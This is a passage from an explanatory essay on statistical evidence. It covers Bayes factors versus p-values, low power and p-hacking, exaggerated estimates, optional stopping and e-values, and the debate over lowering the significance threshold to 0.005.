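A risk of 6% is close to what someone would expect if they mistook the p-value for the probability of H0. Colquhoun argues that the two nearly agree because the calculation counts results that the researcher didn't get.

His calculations also show that power hardly affects the Bayes factor when p = 0.05. With 4, 8 and 16 people per group, power is 22%, 46% and 78%, and the Bayes factors are 3.1, 3.9 and 2.8. But when p = 0.001, they are 8, 34 and 100. An effect of one standard deviation would rarely produce such a small p-value with only four people per group, so the result supports that effect less strongly. Colquhoun later acknowledged in *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'* (2019) that there are endless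 ways to calculate the false positive risk and that his choice was arbitrary. The risk of 26% assumes a true effect of exactly one standard deviation, and a different H1 would change it.

Kevin Lang estimated both kinds of risk for economics by modelling the t-statistics in leading journals. According to a summary of *On the Credibility of the 'Credibility Revolution'*, about 41% of rejected null hypotheses with a t-statistic below 10 are likely to be true, compared with 65% of those that researchers narrowly rejected.

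### The threshold for genome-wide studies

Geneticists have used the same formula to choose a significance level. Early studies that searched for links between genes and diseases used ordinary thresholds, and few of their findings held up. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a large British collaboration, worked backwards from the odds it wanted. As Bayarri and colleagues describe it, the consortium assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 that any given variant matters, took the power to be 50%, and wanted posterior odds of 10 to 1. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

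alpha = prior odds × power / desired posterior odds = 0.00001 × 0.5 / 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The consortium reported 21 associations at this level, and later studies confirmed nearly all of them. Geneticists have since adopted a stricter level of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

The odds of 10 to 1 apply to the average significant finding. A p-value of exactly 5 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a z of 5.03, which under the same assumptions gives a Bayes factor of about 150,000 and posterior odds of only 1.5 to 1. A borderline finding is therefore much less secure than the threshold's derivation suggests. Nearly all 21 findings held up, which suggests that many were well beyond the threshold or that the prior odds were too pessimistic.

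### Is low power a reason to doubt a result?

Since Ioannidis's article, critics have often dismissed significant findings because the study was "underpowered". Lengersdorff and Lamm (2025), in *With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?*, argue that low power alone gives little reason to dismiss a significant finding that researchers already have. They don't defend running underpowered studies, which usually fail to detect the effects being tested.

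They argue in part that the criticism makes no sense within frequentist statistics, the school that significance tests belong to. A frequentist assigns probabilities only to repeatable events. An effect either exists or it doesn't, so a frequentist can't call it "probably" absent. The claim that a significant result is likely to be false requires a prior probability, which frequentists reject as meaningless.

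This is a fair point about a single hypothesis, but a frequentist can still ask what share of a field's significant findings are false, since that is an ordinary frequency. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes a similar point in *Review of "With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?"*. Chance alone would explain five significant results from 100 trials of antibiotics, but if 50 are significant, most of those effects are probably real. A significant result is therefore more credible in a field where many other studies also find significant results, and low power makes such results rarer. However, it is difficult to decide which studies belong to the same field as the one in question.

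Lengersdorff and Lamm also argue that a Bayesian can learn a fair amount from a significant result in a study with low power. With even prior odds, the probability of an effect after a significant result is 94% if the study had 80% power, 91% if it had 50%, and 80% if it had 20%. The difference is much larger for an initially improbable hypothesis: with prior odds of 1 to 10, the probabilities are 62%, 50% and 29%. If the reader knows that the p-value was exactly 0.05, the study with 20% power provides as much evidence as the one with 80% power.

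A study also has a different power for every effect size. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* emphasises this when explaining Lengersdorff and Lamm's argument. The study with 50 observations in the running example has 11% power for an effect of 0.1, 29% for 0.2 and 94% for 0.5. Calling it underpowered means little unless the critic says which effects are realistic. Schimmack considers this technically true but unhelpful. He defines an underpowered study as one with less than a 50% chance of detecting the true effect, and says true effects are often smaller than the published estimates from small studies.

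Schimmack's main objection is that a Bayesian calculation misses the purpose of power, which is to make sure that studies detect real effects. He asks what researchers do when a study with 50% power fails to reach significance. Lengersdorff and Lamm's argument assumes that researchers obtained their result honestly, and Schimmack thinks this assumption makes the argument irrelevant in practice.

Both sides agree that dishonest or careless reporting can destroy a result's value, but they disagree about whether low power is good evidence of such reporting. Deborah Mayo takes an intermediate position in *How to tell what's true about power* (2017). If a field allows researchers a lot of flexibility and a study had little power for any realistic effect, a critic might reasonably suspect that its authors tried repeatedly and reported only the success. But this is a challenge to the test's assumptions,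 and she thinks the critic should raise it openly.

Schimmack himself rejects a simple link between power and credibility in *Credibility in Economics*, which reanalyses about 168,000 estimates. About 51% of them were significant, but he calculates that only 27% would have been significant without selective reporting. Even so, false alarms can make up only a limited share of the significant results. Suppose 270 of 1,000 tests are significant at the 5% level. The share of false alarms is highest if every real effect is detected, which means about 232 real effects and 768 true null hypotheses. The true nulls then produce about 38 false alarms, or 14% of the significant results.

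Lang's estimate of 41% for economics is about three times as high. By the same bound, it can be right only if no more than about 11% of tests would be significant without selective reporting. The two analyses show how much such estimates depend on the correction for missing results, but they use different collections of results and different models, so we can't tell from them which figure is closer to the truth.

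### Repeated attempts and flexible analysis

Selective reporting doesn't always change the Bayes factor. If each research question gets one study and journals publish only the significant results, a published result still has a Bayes factor of power/alpha, because that ratio already takes into account that the result was significant. The unpublished studies don't weaken this evidence, because they tested other questions.

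Failed attempts at the same question do. Suppose a researcher is willing to run a study up to five times, stops at the first significant result, and reports only that one. If H0 is true, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 80% power it is almost 100%, and with 20% power it is 67%. The Bayes factors for someone who knows about this policy, but not how many attempts there were, are:

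| Power | p below 0.05, one attempt | p below 0.05, up to five attempts | p = 0.05, one attempt | p = 0.05, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 16 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Every attempt is another chance to get a p-value near 0.05. The researcher makes 4.5 attempts on average if H0 is true, compared with 1.25 if the effect is real and power is 80%, so the Bayes factor is multiplied by 1.25/4.5. With 20% power it shrinks less, because the researcher usually needs several attempts even when the effect is real.

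High power therefore doesn't protect against this kind of reporting, as *Powerful Myths* also argues. When an effect doesn't exist, large and small studies both fail to reach significance 95% of the time, so researchers are equally tempted to try again. Schimmack answers that running 20 studies with 40 people each is easier than running one with 4,000. If a team with 20% power tries up to 20 times, its Bayes factor for a significant result is only 1.5, while a team with 80% power that can run only one study keeps its 16. In that situation, a small sample is a reason for doubt because it makes many attempts feasible. The Association for Psychological Science article counters that nobody has shown that researchers with less power use questionable practices more often. Large studies may also create temptations, since a null result is disappointing after so much expense.

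Researchers can also make several attempts with one data set, by changing the outcome, leaving out some participants or adding control variables until the p-value drops below 0.05. This is known as p-hacking. Ioannidis represents all such practices by u, the share of analyses that should have come out non-significant but end up as reported findings anyway. The Bayes factor becomes

BF10 = [power + u × (1 − power)] / [alpha + u × (1 − alpha)]

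| Power | u = 0 | u = 10% | u = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 16 | 5.7 | 2.6 |

When u is 10%, a reported finding from a study with 80% power is weaker evidence than one from an unbiased study with 30% power. The false positive rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, while the true positive rate rises only from 80% to 82%.

Goodman and Greenland object that this term rules out convincing evidence in advance. With u at 10%, even perfect power gives a Bayes factor of only 6.9. A stricter alpha can raise it to 10 at most, because 10% of the results that miss the threshold are still reported as findings. Ioannidis accepts that bias sets such a limit, and the limit may be realistic for outright fabrication. But p-hacking mostly produces p-values not far below 0.05, since pushing a p-value from 0.2 down to 0.04 takes much less effort than pushing it to 10⁻⁸.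 The table is therefore reasonable for a paper that reports only "p < 0.05" but too harsh for one that reports an extremely small p-value.

### Why significant estimates from small studies are too large

A low-powered study can be decent evidence that an effect exists and still give a very poor estimate of its size. With 50 observations, an estimate has to be at least 0.277 above or below zero to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.77 times the true effect.

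The table gives the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign:

| True effect | Power, n = 50 | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.34 | 3.4 times |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0.37 | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 56% | 0.40 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.52 | 1.03 times |

When the true effect triples from 0.1 to 0.3, the average significant estimate rises only from 0.34 to 0.40. Readers who see only the significant results can therefore learn very little about the size of the effect. With 5,000 observations, the cut-off is 0.028 and almost every study of an effect of 0.1 is significant, so the significant estimates barely exaggerate the effect.

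This bias comes from selecting significant results, not from small samples themselves. If researchers published every result, the estimates from small studies would scatter widely but would be right on average. Selection causes more bias in small studies because their larger standard errors mean an estimate must be larger to reach significance. A journal that prefers significant results is enough to cause the bias, even if no one is dishonest.

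A significant result in a small, noisy study does not mean the effect must be large. D'Agostino McGowan mentions Andrew Gelman's name for assuming that it does, the "What doesn't kill my significance makes it stronger" fallacy.

The exaggeration also misleads people who try to repeat a study. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and a study with 50 observations reports a typical significant estimate of 0.37. A second team that uses this estimate to plan for 80% power will collect about 59 observations. Its real power will be 34%, so it will probably miss the effect.

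## When the sample size depends on the results so far

So far we have assumed that researchers fix the sample size in advance, or that a study ends for reasons unrelated to its results. In practice, researchers often look at the data as they arrive and stop once the result is good enough. Statisticians call this optional stopping.

Suppose a study gives p = 0.08. The researcher adds as many as four more batches of data, each a quarter the size of the original sample, and recalculates the p-value after each one. Bayarri and colleagues put the chance of reaching 0.05 at some point at two in three. The chance is that high partly because the effect may be real, but it is still about one in three if the true effect is exactly zero.

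A researcher who can keep adding data and retesting without limit is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true. Each time the sample grows a hundredfold, the old z contributes only a tenth of its value to the new z, so the study gets another, almost independent 5% chance of a false positive. A stricter cut-off such as 0.005 will also be reached eventually, but it takes longer.

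Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. In each trial, the simulated researchers tested the data after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. By the tenth look, 19.5% of the trials had produced a false positive, and by the hundredth 37.6% had, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. When the researchers instead stopped only if an e-value reached 20, 2.2% of the trials gave a false positive. The e-value in this simulation was the Bayes factor with a prior spread of 0.5, recalculated at every look.

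### Whether the stopping rule matters

Many Bayesians think the reason a study stopped doesn't affect the strength of its evidence. Suppose the small study ended at 50 observations because the p-value had just reached 0.05. Under either hypothesis, the probability of this outcome is the probability of the 50 observations multiplied by the probability that the researcher would stop after seeing them. The decision to stop depends only on the data, so the second probability is the same under H1 and H0 and cancels out of the ratio. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.6 whether the researcher planned 50 observations or stopped there because of the result.

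A p-value depends on the stopping rule, including what the researchers would have done if the results had been different. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1. The researchers tell their boss that the result is promising, and he offers to pay for 30 more patients, but withdraws the offer when he hears the p-value. The trial ends at 50 patients, as planned, but the usual p-value is no longer valid because a different result from the same 50 patients would have led to a larger trial.

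They also retell a story by John Pratt about an engineer who measures voltages with a meter that can't read above 10. None of her readings is that high, but her statistician says he must redo the analysis, because the meter would have cut off any higher reading. He drops the objection when she says she would have used a second meter for high readings. The next day she finds that the second meter was broken, and he says he must redo the analysis after all. She is astounded, because she learned the same thing she would have learned if the second meter had worked.

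A frequentist can answer that unrealised results matter because they determine how often a method misleads people. Bayes factors can also mislead more often when researchers decide when to stop based on the results. With 50 observations and a prior spread of 0.5, BF10 reaches 3 in only 2.3% of studies of a true null. If researchers check after every observation and stop as soon as BF10 reaches 3, the share can rise to almost 33%.

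Bayesians reply that stopping at 3 also becomes more common when the effect is real. A study is at least three times as likely to stop with a Bayes factor of 3 or more under H1 as under H0, so with even prior odds, at least three-quarters of the studies that stop this way have found a real effect. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder checked this kind of claim by simulation in 2014, and de Heide and Grünwald repeated his work in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), simulating 20,000 studies under each hypothesis. The calculated odds still matched the actual proportions of real and absent effects when studies stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations.

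But the simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis assumed. De Heide and Grünwald then tried a default Cauchy prior on studies in which every real effect was exactly 0.3. The calculated odds were slightly wrong with a fixed sample size and much less accurate with optional stopping. In studies that stopped early, the calculated odds were clearly higher on average than the actual odds. The Bayesian assurance about stopping therefore depends on how accurate the effect prior is. Frequentists want a limit on false alarms that holds even if the effect prior is wrong, and some Bayes factors provide one.

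### What an e-value is

An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a bet in which a gambler pays one dollar for a ticket that pays out the e-value in dollars. If the null is true, the ticket pays out at most one dollar on average, so a large payout is evidence against the null.

For example, a ticket might pay 32 dollars if a coin lands heads five times in a row, and nothing otherwise. With a fair coin, the average payout is 32 × 1/32 = 1 dollar. After five heads, the Bayes factor for a two-headed coin over a fair coin is also 32.

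The same is true of any Bayes factor against a fully specified null, meaning one that gives every possible result a definite probability. Let f0(x) and f1(x) be the probabilities of the data x under H0 and H1. If H0 is true, the average Bayes factor over all possible data is

Σ f0(x) × f1(x)/f0(x) = Σ f1(x) = 1

The last step holds because the probabilities under H1 add up to 1. It holds for any effect prior used in f1, as long as the researcher chose the prior without using the data.

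Some e-values aren't based on a serious alternative hypothesis. If a compression program shortens a long string of supposedly random coin flips by 10 bits, then 2^10 = 1,024 is an e-value against the claim that the flips were random, but that is no reason to think the program describes how the coin works. A small e-value doesn't necessarily favour the null, either. A ticket that always pays one dollar satisfies the definition, but its payout gives no information about the coin.

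### Why the Bayes factor rarely reaches 20 under a true null

With a fixed sample size, the average Bayes factor against a true null is no more than 1, which limits false alarms. If more than one in 20 studies of a true null gave a Bayes factor of 20 or more, those studies alone would push the average above 1.

Each new observation multiplies the Bayes factor by the observation's probability under H1 divided by its probability under H0, both given the earlier data. If H0 is true, this multiplier averages 1 whatever the earlier data were. The running Bayes factor therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on a fair bet in each round.

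Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars, or after N rounds if that never happens. No rule for quitting makes a fair game profitable, so the gambler's average final wealth is 1 dollar. Let q be the probability of reaching 20. Those games contribute at least 20q to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so

**20q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 1/20**

The result doesn't depend on N, so it holds for any number of looks. If the null is true, the chance that BF10 ever reaches a value B is at most 1/B, which is 5% for B = 20. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general theorem in 1939. An e-process is an e-value that a researcher can update and stop at any time in this way.

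The rate in the simulation was 2.2%, below the 5% limit, partly because the trials ended at 1,000 pupils per group, while the limit also covers studies that never end. The researchers also checked the Bayes factor only after every tenth pupil per group, so they could miss it rising above 20 and falling back between checks.

### A threshold that rises with the sample size

Setting BF10 to 20 in the formula for a bell-shaped prior gives the z that a study needs:

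**z² = [1 + 1/(nτ²)] × [2 ln 20 + ln(1 + nτ²)]**

With a prior spread of 0.5, the values are:

| Observations | z needed for BF10 = 20 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.05 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 3.30 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 3.62 | 0.0003 |
| 50,000 | 3.93 | 0.00009 |
| 500,000 | 4.21 | 0.00003 |

The required z keeps rising slowly as the sample grows. If the null is true, the largest random swings in z also grow, roughly as √(2 ln ln n). This is only 2.1 at 5,000 observations and 2.3 at 500,000, so the gap between the required z and these swings widens. A rule based on p < 0.05 keeps the threshold at 1.96 however large the sample gets, so the swings are certain to pass it eventually.

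The protection comes from the same sample-size penalty that makes p = 0.05 weaker evidence in a large study. With a spread of 0.5, if a researcher keeps collecting data until p = 0.05 and this takes more than 166 observations, the Bayes factor favours the null.

Without the penalty for larger samples, the protection is lost. Suppose an analyst narrows the effect prior at every look so that nτ² is always 8. The required z is then 3.04 at every sample size, and a study of a true null will eventually reach it. The formula of Sellke and colleagues for the largest Bayes factor has the same weakness, since it gives 20 at p = 0.0032 for any sample size. Bayarri and colleagues warn that the formula doesn't hold when researchers calculate the p-value without accounting for optional stopping.

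Aust and colleagues describe Jeffreys's approximation as valid under optional stopping. Their shortcut, 1/(3p√n), requires a smaller p-value to reach the same Bayes factor as n grows. But it centres the prior on the observed effect, so the proof of the 5% limit doesn't strictly apply.

### Default priors that lose the guarantee

The proof holds only if the null hypothesis is fully specified and the prior on the effect size stays the same throughout the study. Many common tests don't meet these conditions.

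Suppose researchers want to know whether men and women vote differently. Under the null, the same share of each group votes for a party, but that share is unknown. A Bayes factor then also needs a prior for the share, and its average under the null is 1 only across that prior. For a particular true share, the average can be above 1, and then the limit on false alarms fails. De Heide and Grünwald list the default Bayes factor for contingency tables, such as a table of votes by gender, among those that can't handle optional stopping in the frequentist sense.

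The standard deviation in a t-test is also unknown under the null, but the guarantee still holds for the test's usual default Bayes factor. Changing the standard deviation only stretches or shrinks the data, and the standard prior for it makes the Bayes factor unaffected by such changes. No prior does the same for the unknown share of votes.

Other default priors depend on the design of the study. In regression, a popular default sets the spread of possible effects using the values of the predictor, such as the doses of fertiliser given to different plants. If the researcher adds three plants to the original 20, the prior changes. It isn't clear whether the decision to stop should use the prior for 20 plants, for 23 or for the largest number the researcher might grow. If the researcher recalculates the prior at each look, the result is a series of separate bets, and the argument about a gambler's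 wealth doesn't cover someone who can switch between them.

Jeffreys's default prior for a coin's chance of heads depends on the stopping rule. If the number of tosses is fixed, the prior makes a chance within 0.01 of zero or one about ten times as probable as a chance between 0.49 and 0.51. If the researcher plans to stop after three heads in a row, the total probability under the prior is infinite. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who used the fixed-sample version whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under that prior, and most refused. They conclude that such priors are tools for particular tasks and should come with instructions about where they work.

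### The price in power

Protection against unlimited looking makes real effects harder to detect. Patra and Jha repeated their simulation with a true effect of 0.2 and compared the Bayes factor rule with an ordinary test planned for a single sample size:

| Pupils per group | Bayes factor has reached 20 | Power of a single planned test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 52% |
| 400 | 48% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 99% |

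A different effect prior changes the size of the loss but doesn't remove it. With prior spreads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the rule had detected between 17% and 21% of the effects by the time each group reached 200 pupils.

The comparison is less one-sided for researchers who can't predict how large an effect will be, because they can stop early when it turns out to be large. De Heide and Grünwald describe a simulation study of the Bayesian t-test by Schönbrodt and colleagues, in which researchers took at least 20 observations and then stopped when the Bayes factor favoured either hypothesis strongly enough. For the same error rates, this method needed considerably fewer observations on average than a standard t-test. Schönbrodt and colleagues set the thresholds for stopping from simulated error rates, and these thresholds were lower than 20. With a threshold of 7, for example, the Bayesian test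 missed fewer than 4% of effects of 0.3 or more.

Researchers can lose less power if they plan when to look at the data. With one look halfway through, they could require a p-value below about 0.005 at that point and below about 0.048 at the end. These thresholds keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, but they don't account for unplanned looks.

### Turning a p-value into an e-value

Readers who have only a p-value can convert it into an e-value with

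**e = κ × p^(κ−1)**

where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose before seeing the p-value. Under a true null, where all p-values are equally likely, this expression averages exactly 1. With κ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2. Reaching 20 takes a p-value of about 0.0006.

Sellke and colleagues used the same curves for their bound, which is the height of the highest curve at the observed p-value. For p = 0.05, it is 2.5. The bound isn't an e-value, because the curve is chosen after seeing the p-value, and a gambler has to choose the bet before seeing the result.

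Converting p-values to e-values is useful for combining studies when one result determines whether the next study takes place. If the trial with 50 patients and p = 0.1 had continued with 30 more, the researchers could have converted each batch's p-value separately and multiplied the results. The first batch gives an e-value of 1.6. For the product to reach 20, the second batch would need an e-value of 12.6, which requires a p-value of about 0.0016 from those 30 patients alone. When the effect is real, an e-value designed for the problem usually grows much faster than one converted from p-values. Conversion also can't correct a p-value that a researcher reached by looking repeatedly within one batch, because the formula assumes that the p-value was valid.

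In the other direction, 1 divided by an e-value is a valid p-value, but it is usually much larger than the ordinary p-value. In one of Patra and Jha's examples, a trial with 100 pupils per group has an ordinary p-value of 0.034. Its Bayes factor is 2.2, which converts to a p-value of 0.46.

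## Which standard of evidence should replace or keep p below 0.05

In 2018, 72 researchers from many disciplines proposed lowering the usual significance level from 0.05 to 0.005, but only for new discoveries, which *Questions and Answers* (Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues, 2017) defines as relationships that multiple studies have not yet demonstrated. Researchers could still publish results with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05, but would call them "suggestive". Many of the 72 would have preferred to replace significance tests altogether, but they settled on a new cut-off because it was simple and researchers could adopt it at once. Under their rule, both studies in the running example would be suggestive.

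### The case for 0.005

One of their arguments was that p = 0.05 is weak evidence. Using bounds like those described earlier, they put its Bayes factor at 2.5 to 3.4, compared with 14 to 26 for p = 0.005. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that these figures apply only to two-sided tests of an exact null, and that other tests would imply other cut-offs. The Bayes factor for a given p-value also depends on sample size. With a prior spread of 0.5, a result that just passes the stricter cut-off has a Bayes factor of 10 with 50 observations, which is fairly good evidence, but only 1.4 with 5,000, which is almost none.

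They also argued that the 0.05 level lets through too many false positives. Prediction markets, in which people bet on which findings will replicate, and an analysis of replication results both suggested that psychologists test about ten false hypotheses for every true one. With those prior odds, testing 1,000 false hypotheses at the 0.05 level produces about 50 false positives, while testing 100 true ones produces at most 100 correct findings. At least a third of the significant findings are then false, even if every study has perfect power. At the 0.005 level, the minimum is about 5%.

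Real studies have less than 100% power, and lowering the cut-off reduces it further. The table starts with 1,100 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and studies that have 80% power at the 0.05 level.

| Policy | False alarms | Real effects found | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0.05 | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Level 0.005, same studies | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Level 0.005, 70% more participants in every study | 5 | 80 | 6% |
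| Level 0.005, 70% larger but fewer studies, same total number of participants | 3 | 47 | 6% |

The 70% comes from the usual formula for planning a study with 80% power. In the running example's test, the number of observations needed to detect an effect δ is

**n = [(z needed for significance + 0.84) / δ]²**

Lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the required z from 1.96 to 2.81. For an effect of 0.2, the required sample size rises from 197 to 333. Lakens and colleagues report that the same change in level would require 88% more participants for a one-sided test.

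The 72 authors expected science to save more than this by no longer building on false findings. If researchers get no extra money, they avoid 47 false alarms but miss 33 real effects that they would otherwise have found (last row of the table). Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to follow up a false finding, which differs enormously between a psychology experiment and a drug. Lakens and colleagues also worry that larger original studies would leave less money for replications. Researchers might rely even more on students and online volunteers, because it is hard to recruit large numbers of people with a rare genetic variant, for example.

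The "suggestive" label makes the loss smaller than it looks. If researchers run the same studies and only lower the significance level, 75 results move from significant to suggestive, and 30 of them are real effects. "Suggestive" fairly describes a result with a 40% chance of being right. The label would help less if journals treated suggestive results the way they now treat non-significant ones.

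A stricter cut-off can also help people who would prefer not to find an effect. Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, criticises the assumption that researchers always have an incentive to discover something. People with a stake in a treatment would rather report no excess of side effects. With a cut-off of 0.005, they could describe a doubling of side effects as not significant if its p-value were 0.01.

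Two of the 72 authors, Berger and Benjamin (2019), later recommended in *Three Recommendations for Improving the Use of p-Values* that researchers report the largest possible Bayes factor alongside the p-value, using the formula of Sellke and colleagues, and multiply it by their prior odds. This bound is 2.5 for both studies in the running example, so a reader with prior odds of 1 to 10 would end up with odds of at most 0.25 to 1, or a 20% probability of an effect. Berger and Benjamin would use the 0.005 cut-off only where a researcher can report nothing but a p-value, and they admit to feeling "somewhat guilty" about proposing it.

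Their bound ignores the sample size. They defend this with Bayes factors from more than 600 published studies and meta-analyses, mostly in epidemiology and ecology. The largest Bayes factors at each p-value come close to the bound, so it is a realistic maximum. But a particular study's Bayes factor can be far below it, as the large study's 0.19 is.

### Do findings with smaller p-values replicate more often?

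The 72 authors also cited replication projects. In a large psychology project, 23 of 47 original findings with p below 0.005 replicated (49%), compared with 11 of 45 with p between 0.005 and 0.05 (24%). In experimental economics the rates were 85% and 44%, but these were based on only 16 studies.

Lakens and colleagues tested the difference in replication rates in psychology and got a p-value of 0.015 and a Bayes factor of 6.8. By the standard of the 72 authors who proposed the 0.005 cut-off, this evidence is only suggestive. Lakens and colleagues also argue that p-hacking tends to produce p-values just below 0.05, so findings in that range may replicate less often partly because of p-hacking. With a lower cut-off, researchers might just p-hack their results to below 0.005 instead, although that takes more effort.

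Some of the difference would also appear if every original effect were real. If a study's estimate equals the true effect, an exact repetition has a 50% chance of reaching p < 0.05 when the original p-value was 0.05, and an 80% chance when it was 0.005. Replications in these projects often had larger samples than the originals, which narrows this gap but doesn't necessarily close it. The replication rates fit the claim that smaller p-values are better evidence, but they can't show that 0.005 is the right cut-off.

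The largest recent project in the social sciences gives a similar overall rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. The median sample size rose from 206 in the original studies to 545 in the replications, while the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

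The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original estimates, but original estimates are often exaggerated. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 206 people has about 30% power and one of 545 people about 65%. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed effects that are real but small. Even so, the original estimates would still be too large, since they were typically more than twice the size of the new ones.

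The project's replication rate also depended on the standard of evidence, ranging from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions of success that Tyner and colleagues applied. It was 35% under one Bayes factor criterion and 50% under another, which takes its expected effect sizes from the original study. These rates come from slightly different sets of papers because not every definition could cover every paper. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with its original study, so the original's success counted toward the result.

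An overall replication rate doesn't show whether findings with smaller p-values replicated more often. Tyner and colleagues mention that a first analysis of the same data found only modest correlations between replication and several other possible signs of credibility.

### Choosing a level for each study

Lakens and colleagues agree that a single p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, but they don't want to replace one arbitrary level with another. They follow Neyman and Pearson in treating the significance level as the rate of false alarms a researcher will accept, and they question why it should depend on how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. They would drop the phrase "statistically significant" and have researchers choose a level before collecting data and explain the choice. In animal research, for example, researchers would have to explain how they weighed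 the number of animals used against the harm of a false positive.

Pericchi and Pereira describe a way to calculate the level, which extends an idea from the statistician Morris DeGroot. Give each false alarm a weight of a and each missed effect a weight of b. The researcher wants to minimise

a × (rate of false alarms) + b × (rate of missed effects)

The rate of false alarms is the total probability, under H0, of all the results that lead to rejection. The rate of missed effects is 1 minus the total probability of those same results under H1. Adding a result x to the list therefore changes the sum by a × f0(x) − b × f1(x), where f0 and f1 are its probabilities under the two hypotheses. It is worth adding only if this is negative. The best rule is therefore to reject H0 whenever

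**BF10 > a/b**

A researcher who cares only about error rates therefore ends up with a cut-off for the Bayes factor. The ratio a/b is the prior odds in favour of H0 multiplied by how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed effect.

Suppose a study has 50 observations and the alternative hypothesis is that the effect is exactly 0.5. If the null and the alternative are equally likely and both errors are equally serious, the best one-sided significance level is about 0.04. If the null is ten times as likely as the alternative and the errors are equally serious, the best level is 0.008. If the hypotheses are equally likely but a missed effect is ten times as serious as a false alarm, it is 0.13. All three situations are reasonable, which supports Lakens and colleagues' view that the right level can be above or below 0.05.

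Researchers seldom know the prior odds or how much harm each type of error would do. Lakens and colleagues object to the 72 authors' prior odds of 1 to 10 because the figure means little unless one specifies whether it covers all of science, one discipline or one researcher's hypotheses. The same objection applies to anyone who uses prior odds to justify a significance level. Asking researchers to justify their level may still be better than setting a default, because other people can examine the reasons. But researchers would need to record their choice publicly before they see the results, since someone who already has a p-value of 0.04 can easily find reasons for choosing 0.05.

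### Lower levels for larger samples

If H1 allows a range of effects, the best significance level depends on the sample size. The table gives the two-sided p-value at which the Bayes factor reaches a/b, using a prior spread of 0.5.

| Weight on false alarms relative to missed effects (a/b) | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
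| Good's rule at 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The last row comes from a shortcut by I. J. Good, who suggested converting every p-value to the value it would have had in a sample of 100. His standardised p-value is

**p × √(n/100)**

with a maximum of one half. For p = 0.05 it is 0.035 in the study with 50 observations and 0.35 in the study with 5,000. A reader who keeps the 0.05 cut-off but applies it to standardised p-values would therefore reject H0 only in the small study.

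Good's rule needs no effect prior, and it reproduces the main pattern of the Bayes factor with a single square root. But it is lenient. As the table shows, a standardised p-value of 0.05 roughly matches a Bayes factor of 1 when the prior spread is 0.5, and only 0.67 with a unit-information prior. The rule makes p-values from different samples comparable, but 0.05 is still not good evidence. A Bayes factor of 3 would require a standardised p-value of about 0.01.

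In 2022 Maximilian Maier and Daniël Lakens recommended two ways of justifying a significance level. Researchers can minimise or balance the rates of false positives and false negatives, or they can lower the level as the sample grows, so that a significant result never favours the null hypothesis. Lakens's earlier defence of error control is therefore compatible with a level that takes account of Bayes factors, at least when the sample is large.

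A significance level that falls as the sample grows penalizes researchers for collecting more data only when their results are borderline. In the table's first row, the required z rises from 1.7 to 2.7 as the sample grows from 50 to 5,000, while the expected z for a true effect of 0.1 rises from 0.7 to 7.1. The more serious problem is that the levels depend on the effect sizes the researcher expects.

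### Stricter rules in physics and genetics

Particle physicists traditionally announce a discovery only when a result is at least five standard errors from what the null hypothesis predicts. Five standard errors corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million. One reason the rule is so strict is that physicists search in many places. If they look for a new particle at 1,000 different energies, they should expect about one excess of at least three standard errors by chance.

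Cousins criticises the use of five standard errors for every search, because searches differ in how plausible the new effect is and in how many places the physicists looked. Lakens and colleagues likewise cite physicists who would set the level by how surprising a result is and how much it would matter. In 2011 an experiment in Italy found neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, with a discrepancy of about six standard errors. Few physicists believed it, and the main cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. A stricter cut-off offers little protection against this kind of mistake, because a faulty instrument can produce a z of any size.

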